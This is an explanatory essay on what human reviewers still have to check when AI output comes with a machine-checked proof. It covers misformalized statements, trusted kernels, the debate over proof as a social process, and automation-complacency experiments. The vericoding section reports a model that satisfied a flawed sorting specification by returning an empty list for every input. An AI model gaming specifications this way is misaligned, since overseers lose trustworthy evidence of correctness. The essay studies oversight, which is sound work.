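# What People Still Check When AI Output Comes With a Machine-Checked Proof

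## What a machine-checked certificate settles and what it leaves open

A machine-checked certificate is a formal object, usually a proof, that a computer program can check to confirm that some output meets a stated claim. The output may be a theorem, a program or a circuit design. Researchers have written such proofs for decades, but they were rare because they took so much work. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. AI has made such proofs faster to produce, and Hales notes that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

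Nobody will read 13 million lines, or needs to if the checking program works. But the program only checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, which is the exact claim written in the program's own language. A person still has to judge whether that statement is the right one. Reviewers might spend the hours they save on that judgement, or they might approve the result simply because the check passed.

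### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs precisely enough for a machine to check. Well-known ones include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) give a short example. They define a natural number n as odd if there is a natural number k with n = 2k + 1. The formal statement is "3 is odd", and the proof consists of the number k = 1 and a computation confirming that 3 = 2·1 + 1.

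In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type, much as 3 is a term of the type "natural number". Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the right type. The kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof, does this check. In Lean it is about 8,000 lines of code. Everything else counts as untrusted search, so the term may come from a mathematician, an automated tactic or an unreliable language model, and the kernel checks it the same way.

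Longer proofs build on earlier ones. Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count, and a new proof can cite any of them. The chain ends in axioms. Lean has three standard ones:

- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- Elements that an equivalence relation links become equal once one passes to the quotient, as 1/2 and 2/4 are one fraction.
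- From any nonempty type one can take an element without specifying which.

One command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. If an author leaves a gap in the proof by writing "sorry", the gap appears in the list as an extra axiom.

Definitions deserve as much scrutiny as axioms, and no command flags a bad definition. If someone defined "odd" by n = 2k, Lean would accept a valid proof that 4 is odd.

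The trusted base is everything that the certificate does not prove but that must be correct for the certificate to be reliable. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists what must still be trusted after the strictest available check: the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation of that logic, the tool that runs the comparison, the sandbox around it, and the absence of human error in the theorem statement.

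The logic is the least worrying item. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" (very large infinite sets) is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthens this result by showing that the two systems prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic. A mathematician who accepts that set theory therefore needs no further assumptions to accept Lean's logic for such statements.

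Kernel code is a more practical concern, since a bug in July 2026 let Lean accept a proof of a contradiction. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, attributes the bug to an implementation error rather than a flaw in the logic. By October Lean shipped with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with its own machine-checked proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that users must still trust the compiler, the runtime and the set theory. The official kernel also checked con-leche's proof, so the two are not fully independent. Engineers are steadily shrinking this part of the trusted base, but their work has no effect on human error in the statement being proved.

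### The main kinds of certificate

The simplest kind of machine-checked certificate is a proof of a theorem. For software, the formal statement is a specification of what the program must do, and the proof shows that the code does it on every permitted input. De Moura (2026), *Lean*, a talk from March, gives the example of an AI that converted the zlib compression library to Lean and then proved the result correct. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* mentions that people had already used proof assistants to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems.

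A compiler correctness proof shows that, for every source program the compiler accepts, the machine code behaves as the source program does, so one proof covers all later compilations. A circuit proof shows either that a design has a stated property in every state it can reach or that two designs compute the same function.

A SAT solver searches for values that make a large logical formula true. When it reports that none exist, it can also output a refutation, which is a list of inference steps ending in a contradiction. A small separate checker replays the list to establish that the formula has no solution. People still have to check whether the formula correctly encodes the scheduling problem or geometry question behind it.

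Software and hardware certificates also have a verification boundary, which separates code covered by machine-checked proofs from code that people trust without them. *who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break a Lean-verified compression library by running it over 105 million times on random and malformed input. The testing found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the proofs don't cover.

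### Four questions to ask of a checked proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post written partly in response, lists four questions to answer before claiming that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. Nine days later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used the same four questions as its criteria.

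A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the informal one, by comparing the headline theorem in the code with the sentence in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, this check fails because the code never states the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4.

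This question takes much more work to answer for some results than for others. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. The company Axiom recently announced that the classification of finite simple groups had been formally verified. That result rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

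**Does the code compile?** This can be hard to check. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. A successful build can also mislead. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for newcomers, warns that the build may not include the file with the main theorem.

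**Does the code prove that statement?** Lean's syntax is so flexible that an author can redefine the natural numbers, or addition, and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. To rule this out, a reviewer can write the statement in a new file that imports only trusted libraries, then use a tool called comparator to confirm that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. Answering this question also involves checking the list of axioms the proof relies on. The current manual, The Lean Language Reference, recommends comparator whenever a proof may be "malicious", and it puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

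A proof can pass the check and still be invalid if it exploits a bug in the kernel. To guard against this, people can export the proof and run it through several kernels written by different programmers, on the assumption that the kernels won't all share the same bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) counts 36 such checkers. Breitner, who built con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent attack Lean's kernel without being asked to, so for now the extra checking is a precaution.

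Machines do nearly all the work of answering the last three questions. A small case shows how widely the answers to the four questions can differ. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a self-audit, using the four questions, of the 26 Lean files on a website written by AI agents. Six kernels accepted every file, though two files had needed repair because they no longer compiled under the newest Lean release. The AI agents that read the site counted thirteen sentences that claimed more than the files prove.

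### Three formal statements that miss their target

A misformalization is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the claim it was meant to express. A two-line example from the Xena Project defines "FermatsLastTheorem" as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the two sides are equal when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. The real theorem requires a, b and c to be positive.

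Lean compiles the definition because it allows false statements to be written down, but no proof of this one will compile. The kernel therefore protects against this particular slip, provided that the reader knows the difference between a file that states a theorem and one that proves it. The protection is incomplete because the negation of the faulty statement is true and has a one-line proof, so a system trying to refute Fermat's Last Theorem could return a valid certificate.

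The second example comes from the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. The informal claim is that every prime greater than 2 is odd. The formal theorem assumes that p is prime and that p = 4, and concludes that p is odd. Four is not prime, so the assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from them, even 1 = 2. The kernel accepts the theorem, but it is a vacuous truth, a statement that holds only because its conditions can never be met. A reviewer can test for vacuity by looking for one example that satisfies all the hypotheses. The contradiction is obvious here, but it would not be with a dozen hypotheses that each rest on pages of definitions, which is why hardware engineers run automatic vacuity checks.

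The third example is a specification for a sorting program. It requires that for any two positions i < j in the output, the item at i is no larger than the item at j. A program that always returns the empty list meets it, because the empty list has no two positions to compare. So does a program that ignores the input and fills the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is the example on the University of Washington course slide *Another classic mis-specification*. The specification should also require the output to be a permutation of the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) requires both properties, with a separate proof for each.

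Something very close to this has happened. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with proofs. One specification was supposed to describe a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required that the output be sorted and that, for every x,

x is in the output ⇔ (x is in the input and x occurs exactly once in the output).

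This specification allows any x to be missing from the output, although at a glance it ties the output to the input. If x is missing, the left side is false, and the right side is also false because x occurs zero times, not once. For the input [5, 3, 5], the specification allows the intended answer, [3, 5], but also [3], [5] and the empty list. The model returned the empty list for every input, with a short proof, and Lean accepted it. A test case with the correct answer was in the same file, but only as a comment, which Lean does not run.

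That specification included both halves but put one condition on the wrong side of an equivalence. A reviewer who only checked whether it mentioned the input would have passed it. Testing it on one small list with a deliberately bad output exposes the fault in a minute.

A certificate can indirectly catch a misformalization that makes a statement too strong, because such a statement is often false and then has no proof. The Xena Project argues this way about the classification of finite simple groups, saying that Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the formal statement is right. If the definitions had left out one of the sporadic groups, the theorem would be false. The argument does not rule out definitions that are too loose. If a definition lets in groups that do not belong, the theorem becomes weaker and easier to prove, and the kernel will accept the proof just as it accepted the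 empty list.

Library conventions can also mislead readers. Lean's functions must return a value everywhere, so Mathlib sets a derivative to 0 where none exists. Freer and Subramanian point to a Mathlib theorem that gives the derivative of xᵖ as p·xᵖ⁻¹ without conditions. For the square root at x = 0, where no derivative exists, the theorem holds because both sides are 0 by convention. The theorem is correct, but someone who reads it as ordinary calculus will draw a wrong conclusion.

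### What a reviewer could check, with and without a certificate

Before certificates existed, a careful referee of a mathematics paper or reviewer of safety-critical code had a long list of things to look at. A certificate that passes its checks changes that list as follows.

| Item | With a passing certificate |
|---|---|
| Inference steps: does each step follow from earlier ones? | Taken over, given a sound kernel |
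| Statement: does it express the claim the author makes? | Left open |
| Definitions: do the terms carry their usual meaning? | Left open, with less to read where a vetted library supplies them |
| Assumptions: what does the result depend on? | Partly taken over: software lists the axioms, but a person must judge whether the hypotheses can hold, and whether they do hold in practice |
| Parts outside the proof: runtime, hardware, unverified code, the encoding of the problem | Left open |
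| Whether the proof was actually run | Mechanical, but somebody has to rerun it |
| Novelty: did others prove or build this before? | Left open |
| Relevance: does the result matter for the purpose at hand? | Left open |

With a certificate, only the item in the first row no longer needs checking at all. That check may have taken most of a referee's time on a long technical proof, which is why people expect certificates to change reviewing. Freer and Subramanian predict that peer review will move "from tedious line-checking to evaluating ideas". The notes on auto-formalization predict that the human's job will move "upstream", to judging whether the statements are right and whether the result is interesting. Both are forecasts about how people will behave, and neither text supports them with observations of reviewers.

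### Shift and lapse

A certificate may change what reviewers check in two ways. In a shift, they spend the effort saved on proof steps on checking statements, definitions, assumptions and relevance. In a lapse, they approve the output because the certificate passed and don't check what it leaves open. Both are changes in behaviour, so evidence for either has to compare similar reviewers looking at similar outputs with and without a certificate.

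If reviewers shifted their attention to the statement, they would spend more time on it or write more comments about definitions and hypotheses. Time is a weak measure, since people can look at a page for an hour and miss the fault on it. A better test is to plant an impossible hypothesis or a too-weak specification and see whether reviewers who have a certificate find it more often than reviewers who must also check the proof. If attention had lapsed instead, reviewers with a certificate would find it less often, and records would show approvals that arrive faster than anyone could have read the definitions, or logs in which nobody opened the file that contains them.

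Other kinds of evidence are easier to find but prove less. If a journal's editors instruct referees to examine the formal statement, that shows what the editors want, not what the referees do. A misformalization discovered after approval shows that the review failed, but the reviewers may have read the statement carefully and still missed the error. A collection of such cases does not show how often reviewers miss faulty statements unless someone has also counted the ones they caught.

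Much behaviour will fit neither definition. A referee may skip the proof, read the statement as closely as before, and finish early, which is harmless if the earlier reading was good enough. A mathematician may also accept Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis without studying it, relying on the experts who vetted it. That is reasonable, but it becomes a lapse when everyone assumes that someone else has read the statement.

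## Arguments for and against moving review to statements and specifications

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, while its proof takes hundreds of pages on paper and millions of lines in Lean. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that Lean's kernel check the proof and a person check that the Lean statement expresses the theorem people have in mind. The blog post grew out of a worry in Miranda's Stanford lab that AI tools write faster than anyone can read, and that students feel sure of findings they cannot explain. If reviewers only have to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, their work does not grow with the proof. Miranda calls this scalable oversight, meaning supervision that still works when an AI produces more than people can inspect.

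*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) makes a similar case for software. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every repeated number and return [1, 3, 4]. A language model will typically pick the first reading without asking. A two-line specification states which reading the program must follow, and the user can approve it without reading the code. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) adds that programmers who let an AI agent write the program never understand it as its author would, so they need another reason to trust it.

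At least one mathematician reports working partly in this way. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, and the author checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The author also read the main text in full and reviewed the appendix proofs, so checking the statements did not replace ordinary reading.

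### Short statements can be hard to judge

File sizes support the claim that statements are much shorter than proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) measured the files behind ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. One of the most contested statements was 223 lines long, which a qualified reader could read in an afternoon.

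Few people are qualified to review the statements, though. The twelve statement files add 218 definitions of their own to those they import from Mathlib, which experts have already vetted. A file about the closest vector problem, which matters for quantum-resistant cryptography, uses 40 definitions to state 4 theorems, including its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. A reviewer has to compare each definition with its standard meaning. Two other files needed only three definitions each, so the number of local definitions is probably a better guide to the work of reviewing a file than the number of lines.

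The 223-line statement concerns Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about infinite groups and the operator algebras built from them. OpenAI's model had produced a counterexample, and four weeks later people were still arguing over whether the groups in it had a property the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi treat the dispute as evidence that a certificate cannot settle what a result means. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because by their own account the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, a sound kernel has already confirmed that the groups have the property, and critics should have been looking at the other 20 or so definitions.

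A fault can also be hard to spot in a single line. Kallel and El Louadi give an example from the Kepler conjecture project, which bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. The intended claim was that one constant c works for every packing, but the published version let c depend on the packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "there is a c" and "for every packing". The weaker version still gives the Kepler bound as r grows, so the error did not affect the conjecture itself.

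Lahiri describes a similar problem in a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The function was meant to return the elements common to two arrays. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both arrays and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it.

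An automated test caught the fault. The test starts from examples of correct inputs and outputs and asks two things about a specification:

- Soundness: does it accept all the correct examples?
- Completeness: when the test alters the correct outputs, what fraction of the altered ones does it reject?

Across the whole evaluation, the method found three specifications with wrong labels and two that were inconsistent, all of which the human labellers had missed. Tools like this can reduce the work of reviewing statements, but they still depend on someone supplying the right examples, and Lahiri accepts that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct.

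Specifications for working software are also less compact than the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares specifications from real projects with a benchmark made up largely of textbook programs. The real specifications are longer and less uniform, rely on project-specific concepts, and often cover several interacting functions. Someone new to the project would have to learn those concepts before judging the specification.

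Kallel and El Louadi raise another problem that the short-statement argument leaves out. A referee who works through a proof has to understand the objects in it, and so checks the statement along the way. That check is lost when the referee stops reading the proof. Kallel and El Louadi offer no measurements, but the empty-list programs make the point plausible. A reviewer could easily miss the flaw in the specification, but anyone who opened the code would see at once that it always returns an empty list. This is a reason to look at the output occasionally, even when its proof is beyond doubt.

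### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal proofs of programs could not create confidence. A mathematician with a new theorem explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Others then restate the result in their own terms, generalize it and use it in their own work. Mathematicians come to believe the theorem through this process, and other mathematicians find most of the errors that come to light. Nobody would do this with a 20,000-line program verification, they argued, so people could only believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith".

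Two of their other points apply to specifications. Requirements for a program start out informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step that no proof covers. Real specifications are also often about as large as the systems they describe, and they change daily. The payroll of the French National Railroad, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. If a specification is as long as the code, reviewers save little effort by reading it instead.

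De Millo and colleagues also gave an early version of the lapse argument. They observed that people who believe a structure is provably right tend to remove its safety margins, so that when it does fail, it fails badly, and they called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. The example concerns designers rather than reviewers, but they too dropped a safeguard because they trusted proof.

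Verified compilers and operating systems have since disproved their boldest forecast, that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real system, but their point about the informal step still holds.

Several replies appeared that November in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters to the same journal. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, objected that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, whatever the community thinks. W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, distinguished whether a program meets its specification from whether the specification describes what users want. Only the first can be proved, and Maurer said that specification errors were usually more common in practice. He expected verified programs to go wrong by doing exactly what their authors had asked, such as mailing out a check for $0.00. He also thought a verifier should print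 the program's assumptions and guarantees along with its verdict, which would show the reviewer the statement that had been proved.

Some of the letters that sided with De Millo and colleagues also focused on specifications. Richard Hill, who worked with statistical software, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations, which spent only 17% of their maintenance and enhancement time on emergency fixes and routine debugging, and 40% on enhancements that users wanted. Hill concluded that programmers needed proofs less urgently than ways to avoid wrong specifications. The survey does not show how many of those enhancements corrected faulty specifications and how many met new wishes. Joshua Turner pointed out that writing a machine-readable specification is itself programming, so programmers will make the same kinds of mistakes in it.

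Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, made a related but more sweeping claim. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but it cannot guarantee how a running program will behave, because that program is part of a physical machine. Verification researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, that they had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a shorter rebuttal. Every program meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step, so it is possible to verify a real program. The rebuttal works, but it also shows that readers learn nothing from the word "verified" until they have seen the specification.

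Kallel and El Louadi apply Fetzer's point to mathematical statements. To check by machine that a formal statement matches an informal question, someone must first write the question formally. Someone must then judge whether that second formal version matches the question, and so on until a person decides without a machine check. No tool can therefore remove human judgement altogether, but people can reuse a judgement. After experts vet a statement in Mathlib, a machine can confirm that any number of later proofs establish exactly that statement.

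Later authors have mostly tried to reconcile the two sides. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accept that proof is social and see formal verification as an aid to collaboration. Lamport, in a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, credits the 1979 paper with excellent observations but faults it for treating the most naive advocates of verification as typical. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), De Millo and colleagues were right that acceptance is social but wrong about what people would end up debating. People now trust the kernel and argue about whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

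### The same objections in 2026

Two of the three original authors returned to the subject after OpenAI released its 722 papers. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) objects to machine-generated proofs on grounds of specification, regress and utility.

DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the specification problem with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Euler had not ruled out such shapes, because the concepts he needed did not exist in 1750, and mathematicians took another century to settle on a good definition. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to make similar mistakes at scale and to prove trivial or irrelevant versions of open problems.

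A kernel would have caught Euler's mistake indirectly if the definition of "polyhedron" included solids shaped like a picture frame, because the formula is false for them and so would have no proof. But the kernel would have accepted a proof that used a definition covering only cubes.

The regress objection is that every checker is itself software that somebody must check. DeMillo and Lipton list what a mathematician has to trust, beginning with the language model's chain of reasoning. The compiler and the kernel belong on that list, but the model's reasoning does not, because the kernel checks the finished proof however the model arrived at it. DeMillo and Lipton report that Lean's kernel accepted invalid AI-generated proofs in 2026, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and that Nanoda, a separately written checker, missed the errors too. This is a serious point against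 relying on several kernels and a reason to build better checkers and test them harder, but it hardly supports going back to reading millions of lines by hand.

The utility objection applies even if the specification and the checker are both perfect. DeMillo and Lipton ask what use a proof is if nobody can learn from it, since a certificate conveys a single bit, verified or not. The objection is strongest in pure mathematics, where people want ideas they can use elsewhere, and weaker for software such as a compression library, whose users mainly want their files back intact. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, recounts a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao about an AI-designed cancer treatment that has a formal certificate and has passed a phase 3 trial, although nobody understands how the AI found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it, and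 critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it.

DeMillo and Lipton are hostile to certificates, but they propose a remedy close to Miranda's. They challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can defend the formal definitions and answer questions from the audience. They also say that mathematicians are already spending days examining the definitions in OpenAI's papers. That would be a shift, but they give no names or numbers. The Xena Project wrote in the same month that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on those papers.

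Mathematicians may also have little incentive to do this work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says that by the profession's unwritten rules "definitions are worth zero points". He considers two definitions in an unpublished paper better work than his later proof of a famous conjecture, which used one of them. If inventing a good definition earns so little credit, checking someone else's will earn even less. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that journals make statement review a named role, credit the reviewer, and pay them where possible.

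### Trusting Lean and trusting a referee

The mathematician Friedman (2026) believes results that Lean has checked but, in *Human skepticism and formal verification*, calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman would claim to know a result only after studying it and becoming personally convinced. On this view, a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who concedes only when forced to. Lean mechanizes the skeptic, but Friedman finds a certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a human skeptic.

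By that standard, most mathematical belief already rests on authority. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never read, because referees and colleagues have accepted them. So Friedman's point does not count against Lean in particular, though Lean's authority differs from that of referees and colleagues.

Readers can repeat the kernel's check, but they usually cannot see a referee's report. sunshowers (2026) makes this point in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, replying to the astrophysicist Angela Collier, who had joked about an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis too long for anyone to check. sunshowers argues that the purpose of a formal system is to separate whether a result is valid from whether anyone understands it. Rerunning a very large proof may require a very large computer, but it does not require expertise in number theory.

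A referee who recommends a paper vouches, however loosely, for the statement, the definitions, and the novelty and interest of the result, as well as the steps of the proof. A referee can also ask why the author needs a strange hypothesis. The kernel checks only the steps, though far more reliably. Readers who are used to treating acceptance as a verdict on the whole paper may read "checked in Lean" the same way. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, supports formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by it.

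### A worked count of errors

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI systems produce 1,000 outputs, of which 100 have a proof error and another 40 have a statement error, and that ordinary reviewers catch half of each kind. If every output needed a certificate, authors would have to repair all 100 faulty proofs before the kernel accepted them, leaving only the 40 statement errors. Reviewers might then catch 80% of those if they shifted their attention to the statements, but only 25% if they became less careful.

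| | Escaped proof errors | Escaped statement errors | Total | Total for 5,000 outputs at the same catch rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review, no certificate | 50 | 20 | 70 | 350 |
| Certificate, reviewers shift | 0 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Certificate, reviewers lapse | 0 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Certificate, nobody reads the statement | 0 | 40 | 40 | 200 |

The certificate reduces the total number of errors even if nobody reads the statements. But in a lapse, escaped statement errors rise from 20 to 30, so whether the certificate reduces total harm depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If one escaped statement error does as much harm as five escaped proof errors, the 10 extra statement errors do as much harm as the 50 proof errors the certificate prevents. If the ratio is higher than five, people would have been better off without the certificate. The difference could conceivably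 be large, since a theorem with a flawed proof may still be true, while a wrong specification can mean rebuilding the whole system.

The total number of missed errors also depends on the mix. With P proof errors and S statement errors, ordinary review misses (P + S)/2 and a lapse misses 0.75S, so the lapse is worse in total only when S is more than twice P. That would be surprising for well-known theorems, but less so for software if Maurer was right about which errors are more common. Certificates could also increase S, because translating the claim into formal language can introduce errors, and an AI system that cannot prove the intended statement may prove an easier one.

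Now suppose AI raises the volume to 5,000 outputs, with errors in the same proportions. If reviewers become less careful, 150 errors get through, more than twice the original 70. A user who picks one output at random is still less likely to get a bad one than before, because the share of bad outputs has fallen from 7% to 3%. But the experts who have to find and correct the errors are worse off, because there are more of them to fix.

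The catch rates would probably change, because reviewers' total hours are limited. Suppose reviewers used to spend ten hours on each output, including one on the statement. If the number of outputs grows fivefold to 5,000, the same total allows two hours each. If reviewers spend all of that time on statements, each statement gets twice as much time as before. The increase reduces the time per statement only if statements used to take more than a fifth of review time, or if reviewers don't spend the saved hours on statements.

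Larger increases in machine output would use up any review time saved. Kallel and El Louadi describe the limit with a simple model. If experts have *H* hours and a proper audit of one statement takes *a* hours, they can audit *H/a* statements, however many the machines produce. Using library definitions would reduce *a*. Kallel and El Louadi treat *H* as fixed for some years, although they expect more mathematicians to learn Lean over the coming decades. OpenAI put the computing cost of its August results at under $2,000 per problem, and that cost is likely to fall much faster than the supply of experts can grow.

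Reviewers who cannot read every statement carefully have to choose between skimming them all and reading only some. Suppose they read 1,000 of the 5,000 statements carefully, catch 80% of the errors in those, and leave the other 4,000 unread. Then 168 errors escape, compared with 150 if they skim everything, but 160 of the 168 are among the unread 4,000. Kallel and El Louadi propose labeling each result to show whether only a kernel has checked it or a named expert has also audited the statement. A cautious user could then use only the 1,000 audited results, where 8 errors remain.

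## Experiments on people who monitor reliable automation

The catch rates in that worked count were invented. Psychologists have measured real ones for people who supervise machines, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. They distinguish two ways supervision goes wrong. In automation complacency, people monitor a system less closely when it has been reliable so far, and they miss its failures. In automation bias, people rely on an automated aid's output instead of looking for evidence themselves.

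These findings don't directly apply to certificates. In nearly all of the experiments, the automation eventually makes a mistake at its assigned task, and the researchers record who catches it. A sound kernel doesn't make such mistakes, so a reviewer can reasonably skip the proof steps. Certificates would cause a lapse only if skipping those steps also made reviewers less attentive to the parts the certificate doesn't cover, such as the definitions.

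### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults fly a simple simulated aircraft. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while the computer monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sometimes the computer missed one, and the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key. All participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they were expected to catch its misses.

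For some people the automation caught the same share of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others it alternated between those two rates. The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in all eleven later blocks the variable group caught more of the malfunctions the automation missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the automation shut down for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

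People whose automation consistently missed nearly half of the malfunctions were no more alert than people whose automation missed one in eight. But with 24 participants in four subgroups, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. After about 20 minutes, failure detection differed substantially between automation of constant reliability and automation of variable reliability. When watching the gauges was the only task, the difference disappeared and people detected failures very efficiently with either kind, which suggests that complacency depends on having something else to do.

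These experiments do not directly test whether inattention spreads to other tasks, because all the missed failures were in the task that the automation was supposed to handle. The 1992 report does offer a hint, because steering and fuel management were outside the automation's scope. People who neglected the gauges did no worse than other participants at those tasks, so their inattention apparently did not spread. They also did no better, so the comparison shows no sign that they shifted their attention to those tasks. But a pilot sees at once when the target drifts off center, while a reader gets no such signal from a wrong definition.

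### Errors of omission and commission

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka separates two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid fails to flag it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Skitka gave 80 students a similar flight simulation with 100 events that needed a response. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and almost a quarter followed all six, although they knew the gauges were always right.

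The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They also underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. So people can fail to check a system even when they know it is fallible.

Commission errors have no close counterpart with a certificate, since a sound kernel does not accept faulty steps. Omission errors have a closer one. The students apparently took the absence of an alert to mean that nothing needed doing, and a reviewer could take a passing check to mean that the definitions need no attention. But Skitka's aid flagged nearly every event, so the absence of an alert was fairly good evidence that all was well. The kernel does not check whether the definitions are correct, and a reviewer who understands this may not make the same mistake.

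The students with the aid also steered no more accurately than the rest, so help with one task did not improve their work on another. A separate experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues had the opposite result. People steered more accurately when the computer took over one of their other tasks, and they responded faster to the gauges when it took over steering or fuel management, although practice generally reduced these benefits. Reviewers might shift some of their effort to other work without being asked, but the evidence is mixed.

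Skitka tested whether a second reviewer reduces errors. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction significantly reduced errors. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but left omission errors unchanged.

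The test put the pairs at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work on and only the pilot could press the buttons. With 96 crews divided among twelve combinations of conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from working in pairs. Even so, a journal can't assume that adding a second referee doubles the chance of catching a bad definition.

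### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this research and proposed that both problems come from how people allocate attention. The account runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has several tasks and limited attention, and takes some of it away from the task that a reliable machine is handling.
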